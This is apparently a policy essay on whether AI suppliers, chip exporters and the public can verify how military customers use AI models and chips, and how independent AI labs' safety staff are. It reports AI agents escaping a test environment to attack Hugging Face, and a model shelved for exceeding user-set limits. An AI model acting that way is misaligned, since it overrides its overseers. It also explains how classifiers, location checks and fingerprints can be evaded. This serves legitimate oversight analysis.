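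A more solid advantage of running the model in the cloud is that the customer doesn't hold the model file, so it can't easily copy it and run it without the safety stack. The supplier can also improve a classifier when it learns of a new way to evade it. Both advantages depend on who operates the machines and keeps the records. Claude Gov's risk scores show that monitoring is of little use to a supplier that can't read the results. OpenAI claims full control over its safety stack, but it did not specify in its announcement who stores the alerts or whether anyone may take them out of the classified network.

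#### What cleared staff can learn

OpenAI has promised that its engineers will work with the military on site and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". These people can learn things that no classifier could. They may watch officers at work, find out which other programs receive the model's answers, and ask about a strange request.

OpenAI's cleared staff also work under the customer's rules. People on classified projects normally see only what their own job requires, so an engineer who maintains a planning tool may never learn which strikes it contributed to. The government grants the clearances and can withdraw them. An employee who discovered a breach could not lawfully describe the classified details to a journalist, or to colleagues without a clearance. A treaty gave the inspectors at Votkinsk the right to inspect, but OpenAI has not published any comparable right for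 its staff. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to Tillipman. It is also unclear whether the safety researchers could prevail over OpenAI's own sales staff.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contracts that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They concern agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in 2025 to build prototypes for the military. All four agreements provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Anthropic still couldn't see the military's prompts, so the provision evidently did not give a supplier a view of operations.

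OpenAI may therefore be able to catch a careless customer who openly asks for something forbidden, which is more than Anthropic could do. But this would not verify that nobody has crossed a red line, because a careful customer could leave the purpose out of the request and act on the answer elsewhere.

The Pentagon's acceptance of these terms is also odd. It excluded Anthropic partly because the company might interfere with its software, yet OpenAI claims to run and update live filters on the replacement. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or OpenAI may have less control than its announcement suggests. Tillipman's explanation is that OpenAI's structure leaves the government to interpret the limits and removes the risk that the supplier will switch the system off during an operation. Outsiders could judge better if they had the contract, but neither party would release it in March (The Intercept,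 2026).

### Who may change the filter?

Google reportedly accepted weaker terms. Its agreement for classified work states an intention not to use the model for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But the agreement gives Google no veto over lawful military decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

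A lack of alerts is harder to interpret when the customer can have the filters changed. If OpenAI really sets its own filters, a month without alerts is weak evidence that the customer complied. At Google, it could also mean that the government had the relevant filter loosened. Google would at least know which changes the government had requested. It would learn a good deal about the government's intentions from a request to switch off the filter for surveillance of Americans, even if it had no right to refuse.

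A contract text suggests that the Pentagon wanted something similar from OpenAI. The Intercept received the text, numbered P00003, through its lawsuit and describes it in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The text lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI had to deliver and defines them as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates".

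OpenAI says it rejected this language and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which is a narrower denial than OpenAI's.

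The evidence on whether OpenAI and the government signed the clause is mixed. On 6 February, they signed a separate page recording OpenAI's agreement to a version with the same number. But a draft and a final text can share a number, and both parties now deny that they signed the clause. The later contract for classified networks, dated 27 February, has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the Pentagon blacked out everything below it. Releasing the signed February text would probably settle the question.

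Even if OpenAI had agreed to the clause, that alone would not disprove its claim to verify compliance. A model learns to refuse in training, while the classifier that monitors requests is a separate program, so a supplier could still monitor the use of a model that almost never refuses. The clause would be much harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it will not supply models with their "guardrails off". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means few or no safeguards.

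The episode also suggests how little the public can learn. A court case forced the government to hand over a version of the contract, but outsiders still do not know which words OpenAI agreed to. That ought to be far easier to establish than what an officer did with an answer from the model, because the contract is a written document that both parties hold. Khlaaf objects more generally to relying on AI companies to report the risks of their own products. According to the AI Now Institute, she calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessment instead.

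### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025, Microsoft found that a military customer had breached its terms, but it needed a great deal of help. It sold cloud storage and AI services to Israel's defence ministry under terms that prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after protests by its employees, the company announced that a review, aided by an outside firm, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

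In August the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Much of the archive was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft ordered a second review, and in September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report. It then disabled some of the storage and AI services the unit was using.

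The first review may have been honest. It focused mainly on harm to people in Gaza, while the journalists were investigating mass surveillance and had sources who knew what the archive was for. Staff on the second review examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal messages, rather than the customer's data, which Microsoft treats as private. These records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Large storage bills don't prove surveillance, but they supported the story once the reviewers, like nuclear inspectors in Iran before them, had a tip about what to look for.

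Microsoft's first review was a weak inspection because the company did not read the customer's files and had no tip to follow, so its result should have changed few people's minds. Microsoft was able to act because the archive was on its own machines. But the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article.

### What can a supplier do about a breach?

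Tillipman argues that even a supplier that knew of a breach would have little power to stop it. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company in a dispute with the government usually has to keep working and claim compensation afterwards. The money may come months or years later, long after the surveillance or strike is over. Many of the military's AI deals seem to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual purchasing rules. Under those agreements, the company has only the remedies it negotiated.

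OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. Tillipman argues that termination would come only after the forbidden use had happened, and that the government might not allow it. Hegseth had threatened to obtain Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. The Washington Post reported that the administration would use its powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement. Anthropic was not planning to use withdrawal as a punishment, since it had offered to help with a smooth handover to avoid harming military operations.

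Vague wording weakens the remedies further. In March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a provision that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". An analyst might ask for a summary of a foreign suspect's messages, and the model might also profile fifty Americans who wrote to him. Tillipman points out that the government could call this incidental. To prove a breach, OpenAI would need evidence of the analyst's intent, which its classifiers can't provide.

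The best reply to Tillipman is that a supplier does not need to seek a remedy in court if its safety stack blocks a forbidden request immediately. Tillipman accepts that this may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement. But she asks which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked something lawful, since the contract allows all lawful purposes. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect the lawful use to be allowed. Altman hoped that the quality of OpenAI's models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which sounds as if the government would be tolerating the safety stack rather than recognizing OpenAI's right to enforce it.

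The September court ruling makes prevention riskier for the supplier. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, a live filter that blocks the task could count too. According to National Law Review, the reasoning could even cover a company that sends out software updates or cuts off customers who don't pay. An effective block therefore gives the government a legal reason to exclude the supplier, but without one the supplier has to depend on the remedies that Tillipman considers inadequate.

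Even without a lawsuit, contract limits may still be useful because they give employees, journalists and legislators a standard for judging what they learn. Microsoft did not discover the archive through its ban on mass surveillance, but once newspapers had described the archive, the company had a published rule to apply and did so about seven weeks later. But its customer was a foreign ministry, and Israel had no equivalent of the Defense Production Act to use against an American company.

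### Where the model runs

The arrangement the customer chooses largely determines what the supplier can see. In its own commercial cloud, a supplier knows at least who pays, how much computing and storage they use, and when. It can also scan requests if its terms permit. In a classified cloud, the same information may exist, but only cleared people can read it, and the customer may control the records.

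An integrator is a company, such as Palantir, that builds other firms' models into its own product and sells the result. Its terms with the user may differ from its terms with the developer, so the developer's limits may not carry over to the user. In 2023 OpenAI's policy prohibited military use, but OpenAI employees have said that the Pentagon was using the company's models, according to TechRadar. The Pentagon had access through Microsoft, which was licensed to sell the models and did not apply the same policy.

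If the customer runs a copy of the model on its own servers, it can also remove any filter that came with it, as anyone can with an openly released model. An army with something to hide would prefer this arrangement, but so would one that only worried about losing its network in a war.

| Arrangement | Example | What the supplier can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own cloud | Unit 8200's archive on Microsoft's cloud | Payments, volume and timing, and the content if its terms let it look | The purpose of a request, and what the customer does with the answer |
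| Classified cloud | OpenAI's 2026 agreement | By OpenAI's account, classifier alerts and whatever its cleared staff learn | Work outside the staff's clearance, and other programs that use the answers |
| Through an integrator | Claude Gov on partners' platforms | Feedback from tests, and whatever the integrator or the customer passes on | Prompts, risk scores and the operations they served |
| Customer's own servers | A copy installed at a headquarters | The sale, and any reports the customer agrees to send | All use after delivery, including whether the filters are still running |

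## Can a seller confirm that chips and models sold for civilian use stay civilian?

An AI company that sells to an army knows who its customer is, but products sold to a civilian firm can reach people the seller never dealt with, who may buy them second-hand, rent them or download a copy. For chips, governments can use a long-established tool, the *end-use check*, which is an inspection or inquiry to confirm that the stated buyer has an exported item and uses it for the stated purpose. No equivalent exists for an AI model whose developer has published it.

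### How an end-use check works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues export licences for dual-use goods. In its application, the exporter names the item, the buyer, any middlemen and the intended use. The buyer promises in writing to use the item as described and not to pass it on without permission. For most licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000, the Chinese commerce ministry must also issue a statement about the buyer.

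Before deciding on the application, the bureau can send an officer to the buyer for a *pre-licence check*. The officer looks for signs that the firm is what it claims to be, such as an office, staff and a plausible need for the item. After delivery, the bureau can carry out a *post-shipment verification*, in which an officer asks to see the item, compares its serial number with the paperwork and asks how it is being used. This works fairly well for a machine tool bolted to a factory floor, but less well for servers, which a distant customer can use over a network.

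American officers have no right to enter a Chinese company. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, the officers ask the Chinese commerce ministry to arrange each visit, and ministry officials accompany them. The buyer therefore has advance warning, and the ministry can delay the visit.

In October 2022 the bureau adopted a rule to discourage stalling. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, the bureau can put the company on its Unverified List, which removes the company's licence exemptions. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, and American suppliers then need a licence that officials usually refuse. Export Compliance Daily reports that evading end-use checks was among the reasons for one batch of 26 additions to the Entity List. The rule penalises the company because the check was blocked, so American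 officials don't have to prove that it was hiding anything. The rule seems to have made some checks possible, since the bureau took 27 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List in August 2023 after checking them.

### Three visits a week

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, the bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Only 54 took place before the bureau decided on a licence. It processed about 30,500 applications in the 2025 calendar year, so it checked a buyer in advance roughly once for every 560 applications.

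Export control officers posted at embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would place at least 20 such officers abroad. There were 11 that year, according to the summary on congress.wiki (2025). If that number held all year, each officer averaged nearly 150 checks, or about three a week. The bureau has since requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, nearly double its previous budget, and 290 more enforcement agents, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*.

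The bureau's report breaks the checks down by type but not by country or result, so an outsider cannot tell how many took place in China or how many found a problem. The State Department does give results for its separate programme of checks on arms exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that just under a third of the cases the department closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable. That share is a poor guide to how often checks on chips find problems, because the goods and buyers are different and officials choose suspicious cases to check.

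In 2004 GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the quality of post-shipment visits. It found that officials often did not check whether the buyer was meeting the conditions of its licence, and often lacked the technical training to judge. Some buyers did not know there were conditions. In 2025 GAO reported that the bureau had grown from 403 funded positions to 585 in about a decade. It recommended that Commerce plan its workforce further ahead and give the other departments that review licences all the relevant information. Commerce agreed.

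### Military–civil fusion

A buyer's assurance is also worth less if its government can make it share what it buys. China's policy of military–civil fusion aims to let the army and the civilian economy draw on each other's technology, factories and people. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 has a section on fusion that calls for regular channels between universities, companies and military units, and for AI to move in both directions between civilian and military use. The intended uses include command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 obliges every organisation and individual to accept the lawful requisition of civilian resources.

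Officials in the first Trump administration concluded from such texts that any Chinese buyer was a possible military supplier, whatever it had promised.

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American specialists on Chinese technology policy, argued in 2021 that this view treats a goal as if China had already achieved it. Chinese leaders kept calling for military-civil fusion partly because so little had happened. State-owned arms makers protected their contracts, and private firms had trouble getting security clearances and finding out what the army wanted.

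The two sides are partly answering different questions. The law is relevant to what the Chinese state could take in a war, but what happens in practice is a better guide to whether a particular firm is helping the army today.

Procurement records give some evidence about practice. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024. They identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract, then researched the ownership and history of the 338 that had won two or more. State-owned enterprises and research institutions with old ties to the army made up 11 of the top 15 winners, but close to three-quarters of the 338 reported no state ownership.

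The old defence sector still leads, as the sceptics would expect, but a buyer's private ownership does not guarantee that it stays out of military work. Universities do military work too. Chin reports in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in the two years to the end of 2024, including work on drone swarms and on tracking fast-moving targets.

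An earlier CSET study found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. Both studies rely on what the army and its suppliers chose to publish, so they miss secret contracts, and a contract notice seldom shows which chips or models the winning firm used. A firm that never appears in the records may have no military work or only secret work.

### The H200 licences

The licensed sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China is a test case. Until January 2026, American officials' default was to refuse such sales. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now decide case by case, provided the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions.

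| Condition | Who vouches for it | What might reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The chips perform as the licence application states | An independent American laboratory, which may test a sample | The test |
| China receives no more than half as much computing power from the product as US customers have | Nvidia | Sales and customs records |
| No military buyer or purpose | Nvidia, relying largely on the buyer | Ownership records, a visit or a published tender |
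| No military user connects remotely | The buyer, through Nvidia | The buyer's customer records, or a tender |
| A cloud provider passes no model trained on the chips to an undisclosed user | The buyer, through Nvidia | Very little, since a copied file leaves no gap |

An independent body must test only the chip's performance before export, and that does not depend on who uses the chip. For remote access, Nvidia must obtain the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers and a list of intended users from China, Russia and six other countries. The bureau promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certificates by any method it thinks appropriate, but the rule sets no minimum number of visits.

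Nvidia defended its H200 sales to China by telling the Associated Press, in *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*, that the chips would go to commercial customers "vetted by the Department of Commerce". The department relies heavily on Nvidia's certifications. Saif Khan, a former White House official, predicted in The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* that the government would struggle to enforce the customer-screening rules. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

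For *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), New York Times reporters then visited the listed address of New Matrix, which the department had cleared to assemble H200s into servers. They found an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the building's managers had no record of the firm. When the department approved New Matrix, the firm's registered address was a compound where thousands of companies exist on paper. Two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in the records of companies connected to a private equity firm that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Maginfra, another approved assembler, had a locked room with a few desks. Analysts think it is an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker blacklisted for working with the Chinese military.

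None of this proves that a chip reached the army, and a firm may have an innocent reason for an empty office. But a pre-licence check is meant to find this kind of evidence, and reporters found it with a visit and a search of corporate records.

#### How many chips?

Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first deliveries by August. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

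Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* gives figures as of mid-November. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. About 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants its companies to use domestic chips, was withholding permission for large imports. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from this generation to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, and had now stopped shipping them.

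These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, though Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that the sum may include other products. At that price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales to China, or one of the figures is wrong. Outsiders cannot yet reliably count the chips sold, which should be the easy part of checking a sale.

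#### A university's shopping list

Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* describes a likely failure of the wider controls. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an researches military aircraft and missiles, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. On 21 October 2026 it posted a record of buying two H200s from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. It had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power from Chinese companies, two of them for servers with eight H200s each. Reuters found these deals, and similar ones at other universities, by reading 26 procurement and corporate records.

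EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) points out that the purchase record does not confirm that the chips were delivered or where they came from. The H200 rentals date from January, months before the first licensed deliveries, so those chips almost certainly reached China by another route or were outside the country. Smuggling is one possible route. In March 2026 American prosecutors accused three people of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia.

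The records are weaker evidence of military use. The university bought the two chips for its management school, which is unlikely to design weapons. Its cybersecurity school rented the servers to adapt AI models, and another institute wanted older chips to simulate structures and fluid flow, which could help design either a fighter or an airliner. The case also became known only because the university published its purchases. An institution that wanted to conceal its work could rent through a firm with no known military ties and publish nothing.

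### Where is the chip?

Members of both parties in Congress want exporters to be able to track chips. A chip has no need of a satellite receiver for this, because the time it takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay, *t*. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance *d* between them cannot exceed

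$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Dividing by two allows for the journey there and back.

Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and keeps a server in nearby Singapore. A chip that answers the server within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it, because signals can't travel faster than light. An answer from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't show where the chip is, because the chip could be in China, or it could be in Johor with the delay caused by its owner or a congested network. This check assumes that nobody has extracted the key from the chip, as does attestation of what a chip computes.

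The method is too imprecise to show which side of some borders a chip is on. Hong Kong is roughly 30 kilometres from central Shenzhen, a difference of 0.2 milliseconds in signal travel time, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. The method also can't locate chips stored in a warehouse, because they are switched off and can't respond.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. Chinese officials have reason to dislike the idea, because although a location check reveals less than an inspector would, operators still have to trust a foreign company's code inside their data centres. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether another of its chips, the H20, contained a hidden way to track or disable it. Nvidia denied that it did.

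Checking a chip's location helps most against smuggling, because a chip licensed for Malaysia should not be in Xi'an. It hardly helps with the H200 licences, which allow the chips to be in China and prohibit only certain users. A chip in Johor could pass its location check every day while a Chinese military laboratory uses it over the internet.

The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) describes the American restrictions of 16 November on overseas data centres, which deal with that case based only on whether the remote customers are Chinese. A customer's nationality is easier to check than its purpose, though a shell company can disguise it, and the rule also excludes customers with no military connection. Rules about American chips don't cover the chips China makes itself, which leaves the same gap as India's domestically mined uranium.

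### Models that anyone can download

The H200 conditions prohibit a cloud provider from passing models trained on the chips to undisclosed users. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download, although Alibaba and Tencent regularly publish models. Once a model is public, its developer cannot check who has it or take the copies back.

Meta published Llama under terms that barred military use, but in June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, described a system built on it called ChatBIT. They had trained a version of Llama further on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could answer questions and help with intelligence work. After journalists reported this in November, Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and that the model was outdated.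 A few days later it allowed American national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

The breach became known because the researchers published a paper on their work. The paper is good evidence that they used Llama, since they had no obvious reason to make that up, but weak evidence that any Chinese officer relied on ChatBIT. If a laboratory had built the same system and kept it secret, Meta would have had no evidence of the breach to find.

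Since then the evidence has mostly concerned Chinese models. In June 2025 an American official said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and its suppliers. Later that year, journalists read Chinese tenders, patents and research papers and found about a dozen army tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. 100 Trust, a private company from Taiyuan, has won some of the army's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek's models. The Chinese military banned 100 Trust from procurement for a year for falsifying bid documents, so even the army has trouble checking what its suppliers tell it.

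Tenders like these show that a military office wanted a model, but not whether it received a working system or how it used one. The 2026 evidence is more indirect. Northwestern Polytechnical rented its H200 servers partly for fine-tuning (training an existing model further), and a university would probably start from a model it could download.

Users of civilian models often no longer have to pledge to avoid military use. DeepSeek's early licence prohibited military use "in any way", but in January 2025 the company released its R1 model under a standard open-source licence with no such restriction.

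A developer that still wants to enforce a ban can plant a fingerprint in its model, such as a secret question that only copies and descendants of the model answer in a particular way. To check a suspect system, the developer has to ask it the question. The developer can do this with a chatbot on a public website, but not with a model on a closed military network.

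## Can outsiders confirm that an AI company's safety staff are independent of its product staff?

In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company put the safety department under Mia Glaese, a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the merger as a way to give safety engineers a say much earlier in product design and launch decisions. Outsiders can't tell from the organisation chart whether safety staff gained influence or lost independence, because it doesn't show what happens when Glaese's safety staff want to stop something that her researchers want to do.

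Two parts of an organisation are functionally separate if they have different managers, budgets and powers, so that one cannot overrule or absorb the other. Outsiders can't observe independence directly, but they can ask who has the power to appoint and dismiss the safety lead, set the budget, stop a launch, see the evidence and hear an appeal.

### Five powers and their paper trail

If the head of product can dismiss the safety lead, the safety lead has a reason not to block the next product. Who controls the safety team's budget matters as much, and that budget includes the computing power needed to test large models. A log of every launch, with the safety staff's objections and what happened next, is stronger evidence of independence than a rule that lets them stop a launch. Safety staff also need access to the underlying evidence, because a committee that receives only summaries can't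 object to what the summaries leave out. If they are overruled, they must be able to appeal to someone outside their chain of command.

| Power | Record that would prove it | Can outsiders get it from OpenAI? | Can outsiders get it from Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint and dismiss the safety lead | Employment terms and minutes of the decision | No, only announcements and memos that reach the press | No, only the name of the officer |
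| Set the budget | Staff and computing power given to each team | No | No |
| Stop a launch | Log of launches, objections and outcomes | Only the rule, and testimony about two delays | Only the rule |
| See the evidence | List of who received each test result and incident report | Only the rule on what one director receives | Only the outside evaluators it admits |
| Hear an appeal | File of complaints and their outcomes | No | No |

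Most of these records probably exist in some form. Companies keep minutes, and the software that allocates chips logs which team used them. The obstacle for outsiders is getting access, since the records contain much that a company could reasonably want to hide from competitors.

### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, in return for commitments about the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee.

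Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. The company must also give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's safety decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, but he cannot be a director himself. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments, including a rule that directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding on safety.

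On paper, this gives the committee a strong power to stop launches and its chair a fair view of the evidence. The undertakings do not cover who appoints the head of safety or how many chips the safety staff get. OpenAI (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group below the committee, drawn from several departments, that assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The committee's directors work part-time and rely largely on information from the managers they oversee.

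California's attorney general can see more than the public. OpenAI must give him the approval contract and warn him of any material change to the committee's authority, and its senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. The public gets an annual report, but a public benefit corporation's board decides which benefits and harms to report, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

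Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, examined each undertaking in September. It found that OpenAI had not published the approval contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The group wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which relies on a safety stack and employees with security clearances.

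The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. This is stronger evidence than a press release because lying under oath carries a penalty, but he gave few details. The lack of resistance could mean that managers defer to the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly opposed.

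In the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may be weaker evidence than the critics think. Still, if he saw the committee as the final authority on safety, he might have mentioned it.

The two boards also overlap heavily. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review of the first year, counts only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board: Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Under the memorandum, the company must supply whatever staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably requires, and the nonprofit's board settles any dispute. This is looser than the campaigners' claim that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff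 the safety committee properly. If the committee has no staff, the nonprofit may not have asked for any.

The rule about ignoring stockholders' interests is the hardest to check, because it concerns directors' motives. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant", citing the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in the attack in July 2026 after escaping a test environment. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". This is good evidence of poor judgement, but it doesn't show that the directors considered stockholders' interests, because they might never have heard of the decision. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee.

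Formal powers can also fail when used. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had undisputed authority over the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. An outsider who had read the company's charter beforehand would have known that the board could dismiss Altman, but would have wrongly expected the dismissal to last.

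### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI made a pledge about its safety budget that an outsider could have checked with a single number. It announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

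The wording of the pledge left room for dispute. In an invented example, if OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023 and doubled its stock every year, a fifth of the original stock would be 20 chips, or only 2.5% of the 800 it would have by July 2026. OpenAI could also have spread the 20% over four years or saved most of it for the last year. If it had counted work that made its products more obedient as safety research, it might have reached the target without giving the team anything.

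An auditor could have settled most of this by comparing the chip logs with an agreed list of projects, without reading any of the research. That check would expose less than almost any other in this field. OpenAI published no accounts of its chip use, so the public learned of the shortfall only when people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

### Anthropic's trust and its officer

Anthropic's safety structure also starts at board level, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, rising over time to a majority. Anyone can check who the trustees are and which directors they have chosen. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and it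 did not specify how large that supermajority had to be.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer makes sure that the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Under the policy at the time, Kaplan and the chief executive decided together whether to go ahead with a model, after hearing from the board and the trust. An officer that senior is listened to and sees the evidence, but Kaplan is not functionally separate, because he helped build the models he has to judge and owns part of the company that sells them.

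Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. An outsider who learned that Anthropic had kept training a dangerous model without the required safeguards would previously have known that it had broken its pledge, but Anthropic could now reply that a rival was close behind. Fewer findings would therefore count as a breach, although the new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports.

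The attorneys general have no comparable agreement with Anthropic, because it was never a nonprofit. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a substantial holding can sue a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic for neglecting its public purpose.

Google offers outsiders even less evidence of independence. When it bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never published the members' names. DeepMind's managers spent years asking for a legal structure that would limit Google's control, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. The safety councils Google has described since then consist of its own executives and staff.

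### What a cancelled launch proves

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users set in internal tests. Giving up a flagship product costs a great deal of money, so the decision may suggest that OpenAI's safety staff have real power, but it does not prove it.

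If a company shelves a model its safety staff objected to, the strength of that evidence for their independence depends on how often a company with powerless safety staff would do the same. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that the safety staff have real power, and expects a company where they do to shelve such a model 80% of the time. If a company with powerless safety staff would shelve it only 10% of the time, the news should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 89%. If the figure is 40%, the estimate should rise only to 67%.

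The higher figure seems more realistic. California was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Businesses are also unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a sales manager might have shelved the model too.

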